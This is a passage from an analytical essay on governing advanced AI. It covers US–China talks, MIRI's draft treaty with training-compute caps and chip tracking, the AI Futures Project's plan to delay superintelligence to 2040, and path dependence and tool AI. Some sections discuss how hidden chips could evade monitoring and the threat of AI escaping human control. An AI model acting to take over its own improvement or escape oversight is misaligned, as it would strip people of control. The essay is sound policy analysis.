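Amodei wants legislation to impose some of these delays on every leading company. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's other proposals, which include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely.

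A law can make holding back the better choice for each company, which a promise alone cannot do. Suppose two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with *a* at 3, *b* at 4, *c* at 0 and *d* at 1. If the government fines any company that races more than 1, racing alone becomes worth less than 3 and racing together less than 0. Each company then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. So rivalry between companies in one country is not a reason to think AI is unavoidable, provided their government is willing to act.

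The American government has acted on AI when it saw a threat to its own position. In June, it suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models, but restricting who may use a model does not stop anyone from training the next one. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, in what the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", but the accord has no legal force.

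Mowshowitz is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. The same assumption weakens the case for a stronger law. In Amodei's view, a sizeable number of groups can build powerful AI, so how each of them builds it matters enormously. That is a good reason for common safety rules, but not for anyone to stop. His proposals would slow the companies down without preventing them from building powerful AI.

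### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI throughout 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said one purpose was to keep the most advanced models away from "non-state actors". Both countries shared this interest, since neither would benefit from helping terrorists or criminals.

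The United States and China formally established the dialogue in September, when Xi visited Washington, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, but the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, but neither quoted passage mentions slowing development.

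Trump explicitly refused to slow down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said that a country in front should not open its technology to others. This reverses the logic of the race model, in which a lead gives a country room to be cautious. Trump treats the lead as something to protect, and on that view no lead is ever large enough to allow a slowdown.

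Bessent was more interested in managing the danger. In a 10 November speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Their leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, was meant to advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

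Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The new understanding covers much more than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi also called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

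Competition might push countries past this limit, because a fully autonomous weapon could react faster than one that waits for a person. Both leaders accepted the limit while their countries were competing. But the promise covers how armies use AI, so it would not stop either country from developing a system that could run an army by itself. It would also be hard to check in wartime.

Each side refused the concessions the other would have found most useful. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced AI chips, closing one way for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.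 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute continued after the summit, and the analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought it would test the relationship.

After returning home from China, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the remark alongside his suggestion that the two countries could build safeguards together. He also acknowledged that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell them. That is close to the process Ó hÉigeartaigh describes, in which one country's attempt to win a race gives the other a reason to compete harder. An American official could answer that China was trying to make its own chips anyway, and that export controls at least slow it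 down.

### Would slowing down mean losing?

ChinaTalk questions the rivalry argument's assumption that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would continue at the same speed and overtake them. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, counting from public release, and the true gap may be around two months longer because American companies often keep their best models private for a while. Much of China's speed comes from following, because its companies can distil American models, copy methods that others have already tested and buy training data more cheaply after a few months.

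The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation by Chinese companies cuts that lead by about half. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

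Limits on computing power would set the United States back more, but perhaps less than people expect. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computation as the last, so a large cut in computing power removes only a few steps. Sixteen is four doublings, so on the institute's figures each halving of American computing power would use up a little over three of the 13 months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead or waiting for an agreement with China.

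These estimates could change quickly. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data available for distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. If this keeps working, Chinese progress will depend less on American progress, and the Americans will lose more of their lead if they slow down. But customers can still see what an AI system does when it writes and tests software, so Chinese companies may continue to learn from American systems in one of the most important fields.

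The argument also works only for a slowdown. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies at their present speed would catch up in about seven to nine months and could then move ahead. Catching up would take longer if they had come to rely on following American companies. A long halt would therefore require either Chinese participation or American leaders who would rather come second than build a technology they thought too dangerous.

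Nobody knows whether China would join a mutual slowdown. Neither the US nor China has publicly offered to slow down if the other does, so neither has learned how the other would respond. Until one makes that offer, their refusal to slow down is poor evidence that a mutual slowdown is impossible. They could be in a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer that both slow down but races if it expects the other to race. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in December.

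## What would it take to halt advanced AI and keep it halted?

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to halt advanced AI, they would still need a way to make everyone comply and keep complying. The debate over whether that is possible predates today's AI. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would give small groups the power to do enormous harm, because he thought using them might take little more than knowledge, while nuclear weapons take rare materials and large facilities. He proposed relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the search for certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would look for violations, and scientists would follow a code of ethics and report anyone who broke it.

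Kurzweil's forecasts had helped prompt Joy's essay, and Kurzweil answered it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He accepted narrow bans, such as one on tiny machines that could copy themselves in the wild. But he thought giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian government and deny people great benefits. He also thought it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it.

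Bostrom's four difficulties with a chosen plateau also apply to a halt to advanced AI: enough people must want it, it must hold everywhere, it must last, and enforcing it must not itself transform human life. He was thinking of technological development in general, so a temporary halt to one kind of AI would be easier in all four respects.

### Enough people must want it

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They admit neither government was worried enough to sign it in mid-2025, but they think leaders would act if they understood the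 danger. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still refuse a share in a stronger international system. They might prefer weaker AI that they control if the international system exposed their research and limited their armed forces.

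Support for a ban must also last once people experience its drawbacks. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal to delay superintelligence, points out that the United States once banned alcohol. Americans wanted that ban enough to amend their constitution, but they repealed it after 13 years.

### Chips are easier to find than ideas

Joy's reason for expecting control to be hard does not yet apply to the most advanced AI. Companies train it on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town or a city. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the 2040 proposal, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, can design such chips, and only a few factories can make them. All of these factories are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the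 two. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

MIRI's draft treaty therefore limits *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without either. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so both exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

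To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. The proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

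If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips could finish a 10²² FLOP training run in about a week and a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about two years. The largest known training run of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to outside estimates, which would take the same 16 chips about a thousand years. A group small enough to escape inspection therefore could not get far past the cap on training.

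A halt of this kind would leave modern computing almost untouched. Phones, office computers and ordinary websites do not need large clusters of AI chips, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised AI such as the software in self-driving cars. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes something similar in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), with legal caps on the computation used to train or run any AI system. He wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability, while allowing systems with only one or two of these features. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he predicts that the AI industry would remain enormous, because companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised.

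The halt would have to be worldwide, because if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would soon overtake it. Even if China stopped too, Scher and colleagues expect that someone elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years. Under the treaty they propose, members would offer other countries security and access to permitted AI, and use export controls and sanctions against those that refused to join. If these failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a project, which could lead to an attack on a country that never signed the treaty.

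### The chips nobody finds

No search would find every chip. Astral Codex Ten gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. As the total grows, the same untraced share represents more computing power. In the group's scenario, which Hamamoto describes, 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2029 equals about 2,800 H100s, which puts the total at about 280 million. Investigators at first cannot trace about 1 per cent of chip sales. They later find half of those chips, leaving the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. Working together at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, these could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in about four days.

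In practice, most of those chips would be scattered among smugglers and small buyers, and anyone who collected them would have to power and cool them in secret. A covert project would also need researchers and many experiments, since a single large training run does not produce superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government hiding 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the estimate depends on how efficiently the hidden project could use its chips, which is hard to predict.

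Waiting makes the search for secret AI facilities harder. Scher and colleagues think large ones probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments might build them once they saw how much was at stake. Inspectors could also leak what they learn about a rival's technology. Bostrom notes a similar problem with security guards, since each added guard is another insider an attacker might recruit.

### How quickly a cap wears out

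A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Suppose the best model before the halt took *F* operations, the treaty caps new runs at *C*, and algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year. A run at the cap could match the old frontier after

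*t* = ln(*F*/*C*) / ln(*g*)

years. With *F* at 5 × 10²⁶ and *C* at 10²⁴, the gap is a factor of 500. It closes in about 5.7 years if efficiency triples each year, and in about 3.5 years if it rises sixfold.

Permitted runs would become dangerous only when they went beyond the old frontier, because the old models would still be in use. The last column of the table shows the case where dangerous AI needs the equivalent of 100 times as much computation as the old frontier, which makes the total gap a factor of 50,000.

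| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to match the old frontier | Years to go 100 times beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 times | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 1.5 times | 15 | 27 |
| 1.12 times | 57 | 98 |

The bottom row shows what would happen if algorithms improved at one-tenth of the historical pace (the tenth root of 3 is about 1.12).

These figures assume that the cap stays at 10²⁴, that everyone obeys it, and that methods discovered for huge models work equally well in small ones, though some probably do not. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of computing power. If that is right, and the cap stopped all of that progress, the bottom row would be the best guide even without a ban on research.

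Other assumptions also make the table too optimistic. Developers could improve existing models after training, or let them work longer on each problem, without a large new training run. Existing AI could also help researchers find better algorithms, so progress might be faster than the historical average. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone made training about seven times as efficient, which is nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would shorten the halt without much warning.

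Governments could respond by lowering the cap. To hold ability constant while efficiency tripled every year, they would have to cut the cap to a third each year. After a little over four years it would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²², below which the draft treaty requires no approval. If the trend somehow lasted 15 years, a single gaming graphics card could do the work of the largest training run of 2025 in about four days, and inspecting data centres would achieve very little.

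Nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that far, but the human brain is evidence that they can improve a lot. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. At that rate, a person would perform about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, which is MIRI's upper limit. The comparison is rough, because evolution had already shaped the brain before birth, and the right software may be extremely hard to find. Still, it means that a cap of 10²⁴ is not safe in principle and works only as long as people don't know better methods.

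### Stopping research

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce. They say they dislike the idea and that restricting research is normally a mistake, but they see no alternative because researchers could still improve algorithms under limits on chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

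Restrictions on AI research would have precedents, since the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about nuclear weapons. But a nuclear weapon also needs uranium or plutonium, so a leaked design is not enough to make one. A leaked AI algorithm could be far more useful to someone who already had the chips, and nobody could recall it. The boundary between permitted and forbidden research would also be hard to draw, because a better way to train medical software might also improve general AI.

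Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would prefer to make nearly all AI research public. In the discussion of the project's announcement, a critic asks instead for secrecy, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading discoveries. Kokotajlo replies that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to them if governments have the will and can limit the damage. Another participant asks what would happen if the United States and China both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm and kept it from everyone else. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from criminals, but the two governments would still have reason to distrust each other, because neither could be sure that the other wasn't secretly running it.

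### A delay until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its proposal as a story set between 2027 and 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments intervene, delaying superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by a decade. Axios' *First look* reports that the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

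In Hamamoto's summary, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles: slow down whenever safety requires it, publish nearly all research, let many companies and countries reach the frontier, and prefer steps that people can reverse. The last principle means making progress with more chips rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm. Development pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and researchers spend the following years learning to make it trustworthy. In 2040 regulators cautiously allow progress towards superintelligence.

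To discourage cheating, China and the United States each build their new data centres where the other could easily destroy or seize them. China builds in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. A government that broke the deal would lose much of its computing power.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the right delay is decades, not centuries. One reason is that arms control agreements seldom last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He also argues that hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and that cheaper training would eventually let people build dangerous AI with no more equipment than a university has. Delay also leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war and engineered diseases that advanced AI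 might help prevent.

Adding chips during a halt could make its collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 while total computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the race would restart with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as before the pause, and could be much faster than the one the deal had prevented. Limiting chips while research continues is also risky, because better algorithms accumulate and become available to anyone who breaks the limit. A halt is safest when it restrains both, but people then forgo more of the benefits and have more reason to abandon it.

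A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would accept slow progress in algorithms and heavily restrict the supply of chips, which he guesses would gain 15 to 30 years. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and chip factories, but chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. If both were dismantled, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it.

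The proposal would not preserve life as it is now. In the story, the American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, and the employment rate falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038. People eventually hand so much over to AI that they can no longer shut it all down. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." He and his colleagues want a safer transformation, but five of them put the chance of their plan happening at between 3 and 15 per cent, and the chance of a nearly unrestrained race at between 25 and 50 per cent.

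### Watching chips or watching people

Kurzweil's objection about tyranny depends on how much equipment dangerous AI requires. As long as it takes thousands of chips, inspectors need to watch some large buildings and a few factories. If it took 16 chips, they would have to watch ordinary companies and university departments, and if a home computer were enough, everyone. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers would be possible and say it would be morally undesirable anyway. So as the cap erodes, a halt becomes more intrusive as well as weaker.

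Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He gives the example of a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials, and where somebody among billions of people would want to use one.

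According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

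A supporter of a halt can use this argument to favour stopping while training still requires a large data centre, if AI that anyone could train at home would be a black ball. Governments could then police a few hundred buildings and might never have to monitor billions of people. If they waited, they could have to choose between disaster and surveillance of everyone.

An opponent of a halt can use the same argument. Halting AI would do nothing about black balls from biology or a field nobody has thought of. Preventing those might require much better policing and global government, and advanced AI could help provide both. Bostrom did not think stopping technological development in general was realistic or desirable, and preferred to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. His example of sufficiently strong policing is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears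 a device with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He warned that such powers could lead to a disastrous tyranny.

Even a modest halt would concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an executive council that begins with only the United States and China would govern the halt and could change its limits. Those two governments would decide what research the rest of the world may do, and could use lists of researchers and chips against critics or competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its builders can control it. But the treaty would create new powers now, and superintelligence might be decades away.

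What people would lose also depends on what AI could have done. Aguirre thinks they "may lose surprisingly little", because specialised AI can help doctors and scientists without replacing them. He concedes in *Engineering the future* that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He also argues that humanity can wait for safe superintelligence and that almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. People who die while waiting will miss them. But many of the benefits AI companies promise, such as new drugs and better batteries, may not require superintelligence.

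Some supporters of a longer halt would use the time to enhance human minds. In the debate over the AI Futures Project's proposal, one commenter suggests raising human intelligence, perhaps by three standard deviations across the whole population, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. He also mentions copying human minds into computers. Kokotajlo doubts that such a change could reach most people within 60 years. If it did, human minds would have changed enormously, and the halt would still have led to a transformed future.

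### Years, decades or for ever

A halt of a few years looks technically possible with today's chips. Even if algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient every year, which is faster than the historical trend, a capped training run would take five years to match the old frontier. Governments would not need to restrict research much or watch ordinary people, and almost nobody's daily life would get worse, but they would have to act quickly. Alexander thinks the best monitoring equipment is one or two years from ready, so inspectors would at first have to visit data centres in person. Most of the difficulty is political. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

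A 30-year halt with the same cap would hold only if efficiency rose by no more than about 23 per cent a year. Governments would need to restrict research enough to keep progress that slow, or keep lowering the cap and inspecting ever smaller groups of chips. The treaty would also have to survive many changes of leadership and probably some serious quarrels between its members. The START treaties lasted about that long, and human cloning has stayed off limits for a similar time, but the temptation to build advanced AI is much greater. Thirty years is conceivable if a frightening accident makes people want a halt and if building dangerous AI still takes a lot of hardware. If a small group could build it with a few computers, I would not expect data centre inspections to prevent it for that long.

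All of these plans would allow the halt to end. MIRI's draft would end it once researchers had solved the main safety problems and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse. Aguirre would wait for proof of safety, and the AI Futures Project chose 2040 as the end date. Keeping a cap of 10²⁴ for 1,000 years would require algorithms to improve by no more than about 0.6 per cent a year and computers to stay too weak for individuals to exceed the cap unnoticed. A society might then have to stop improving computers in general.

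Bostrom's fourth difficulty is the hardest to overcome here, because watching everyone forever would itself transform society. A permanent halt could avoid such surveillance only if dangerous AI turned out always to need large, visible facilities, or if people rejected it so completely that hardly anyone had to be watched.

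## If transformation comes, what can governance still decide?

If every halt on advanced AI eventually ends, people will still have to decide how to use the technology and who controls it. Bostrom's completion conjecture concerns only which capabilities humanity will have, and two societies with the same capabilities can live very differently. Whether such differences last depends on *path dependence*, which means that early events, and not only underlying conditions, affect how a process ends.

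The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple process of this kind in the 1920s. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles, but nobody can predict where. After *n* draws the urn contains between 1 and *n* + 1 red balls, and each number has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1). A final share near 5 per cent is therefore as likely as one near 50 or 95 per cent, although the rules and the starting balls are always the same.

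Early draws matter most. At any moment, the expected final share of red equals its current share. Adding one red ball to an urn with one ball of each colour raises that share from 50 to 67 per cent, but adding one to an urn with 500 of each raises it by only 0.05 percentage points. Once the urn holds 50 of each, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the final share of red will be between 40 and 60 per cent. If technologies develop like this, a small early intervention can achieve more than a large late one.

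### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) applied this idea to markets in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because manufacturers gain experience and other companies make compatible parts. In Arthur's model, half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If A gets far enough ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and B never recovers.

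Suppose a technology wins the whole market once it leads by ten buyers. From an even start, each technology has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the contest lasts 100 buyers on average. Once A leads by five, its chance is 75 per cent. One technology ends up with the whole market, whereas in Pólya's urn both colours usually keep a substantial share.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In one of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. If the first 30 people had chosen B instead, it would have been worth as much as A is after 30 adoptions, and much more than A as adoption continued.

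The standard example of such a mistake is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it although August Dvorak had designed a faster layout in the 1930s. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found the evidence for this weak. The best-known tests, by the US Navy in 1944, had poor controls, and Dvorak may have been involved in them. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on his keyboard.

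Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally that if people are using a much worse technology than they could be, someone can make money by helping them switch. In Arthur's example, an investor who owned B could sell it at a loss to the first 30 buyers and make the money back from later ones. Large, obvious mistakes should therefore be rare, at least when a company can own the better technology.

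Two equally profitable technologies can have very different effects on people who neither buy nor sell them. No investor gains by correcting that difference, so it can persist even in an efficient market. Governments have the most to decide in cases like this.

### Two neighbours, one technology

France and Germany made opposite choices about nuclear power. In 1974, after oil prices rose sharply, Pierre Messmer's government in France decided to build reactors on a huge scale. The state electricity company repeated a few standard designs and had more than fifty reactors by the end of the century.

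German companies built similar reactors. But in 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, and their movement helped create the Green party. In 2002 a government that included the Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident the following year. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. German power stations now emit several times as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as French ones.

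France and Germany had the same scientific knowledge, similar incomes and linked electricity grids, yet their power systems have differed for about half a century. Neither choice was ruinous, so competition did not force them to converge. Germany had other ways to generate electricity, and it has remained richer per person than France.

### Which inventions come first

*Differential technological development*, a term Bostrom introduced, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. The idea is compatible with his completion conjecture, because even if people will eventually invent both a weapon and the defence against it, they may be able to choose which comes first.

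Suppose people will eventually invent both a dangerous technology and a defence against it, and the technology carries a 2 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe until the defence exists. If the defence comes ten years after the technology, the total risk is 18 per cent. If people develop the defence five years sooner, or the technology five years later, the risk falls to 10 per cent. If the defence comes first, there is no such risk.

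*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) distinguishes between technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it and those that replace it. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which replaces fossil fuels. Drago also thinks that a harmful technology creates a market for its own remedy. For instance, workers who fear that AI will replace them will pay for tools that keep them employable. But after the first coal-powered factories, people had many decades to develop alternatives before warming became dangerous. They may have much less time with AI.

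Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related strategy called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). The d also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving one authority power over everyone. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against epidemics, software that programmers can prove secure, and better ways to check information online. He argues that freedom lasts more easily where defence is easier than attack, as in mountainous Switzerland. Buterin would rather make attacks less damaging than prevent them by watching everyone, as Bostrom's panopticon would.

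The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies future technologies, published a detailed d/acc scenario to which Buterin contributed. In it, neighbourhoods have their own solar panels and batteries, which normally earn money from the public grid but supply power locally if the grid fails. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that batteries are still far too expensive to cover several days, and that growing food indoors under artificial light, another possible safeguard, is very inefficient. One problem described in the scenario is that rich communities could afford such protection while poor ones could not.

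Defensive acceleration also depends on knowing which inventions are defensive. Vaccine research can reveal how to make a virus more dangerous, and AI that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. The strategy is most promising against human attackers with limited means. It is less clear how anyone could defend against a superintelligence that is better than every defender at finding weaknesses. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's large-scale computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give defenders more time.

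### Tools or replacements

Governments can also influence the form AI takes. *Tool AI* helps people do things without having the combination of autonomy, generality and ability that would let it replace them. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre adds two requirements. People must make the important decisions, and a system that acts on its own must come with a numerical guarantee of how likely it is to exceed its limits. Engineers already calculate such numbers for other equipment that lives depend on. Programmers might one day prove mathematically that a person can always switch an AI system off, but so far such proofs are possible only for short programs and simple properties.

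Aguirre acknowledges that tools could still displace a great many workers over a period of years and make scams and political manipulation much more effective. His answer to whether people could manage such systems is "a clear…maybe".

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use history to argue for directing technology towards helping workers. They argue that new machines have raised wages only when they created new tasks for people and workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains. Better farming and mills in medieval England mostly enriched lords and the Church. British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. Their wages rose strongly only later, as new kinds of jobs appeared and workers won the right to organise and vote.

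Taxes are one way to change what companies build. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American taxes came to more than 25 per cent on labour but only about 5 per cent on equipment and software. Suppose a job costs $100 before tax if a person does it and $110 if a machine does. With taxes of 25 and 5 per cent, the company would pay $125 for the person and $115.50 for the machine, so it would choose the machine even though the machine uses more resources. Equal taxes would reverse that decision because the person costs less before tax. But if the machine cost only $10, no ordinary tax reform would save the job.

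Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become that much cheaper. Drago thinks the timing matters even if they are right. Companies have a strong reason to build tools for ordinary people while those people have wages to spend. If too many of them lose their jobs, the market for such tools may disappear before the tools are good enough to compete. In Arthur's model, too, a technology that could have won can be too far behind to attract anyone.

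The Foresight Institute's other scenario describes a world that gets most of its benefits from tool AI. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred such a future, at least in the near term. But one of the people behind it wrote on the forum that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution, which would let people integrate AI into society and prepare for more general systems. Support for a permanent restriction was even lower in a commenter's forum survey, where only one of 39 respondents favoured a ban on AI agents. Tool AI could therefore shape the next few decades without settling what comes afterwards.

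### Who owns it and who decides

The same AI could make a few companies extremely powerful or provide an income for everyone. Aguirre suggests that governments tax AI companies and put some of the money into a public fund that owns shares in those companies and pays dividends to the population. He also proposes AI developed by public or non-profit institutions, and personal AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their users' interests, much as lawyers must. A dividend could replace wages, but it would not give people the bargaining power that workers have because they can withhold their labour, so people would depend on the government to keep paying it.

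Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants to give people wide access to powerful AI. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes his view that the defining question is who will have superintelligence, not whether it will exist. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* describes a balance of power as the foundation of safety. Wide access would make it harder for one company or government to dominate, but it could also give more people the means to cause a catastrophe. Aguirre points out that anyone who has a complete model can usually remove its safeguards. He also doubts that freely available models would spread power very far, since free operating systems have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google.

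TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes much of an essay that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published on X on 22 November 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof, made with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid, according to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. Wang concluded that AI now had the intelligence to surpass people in every field but still lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

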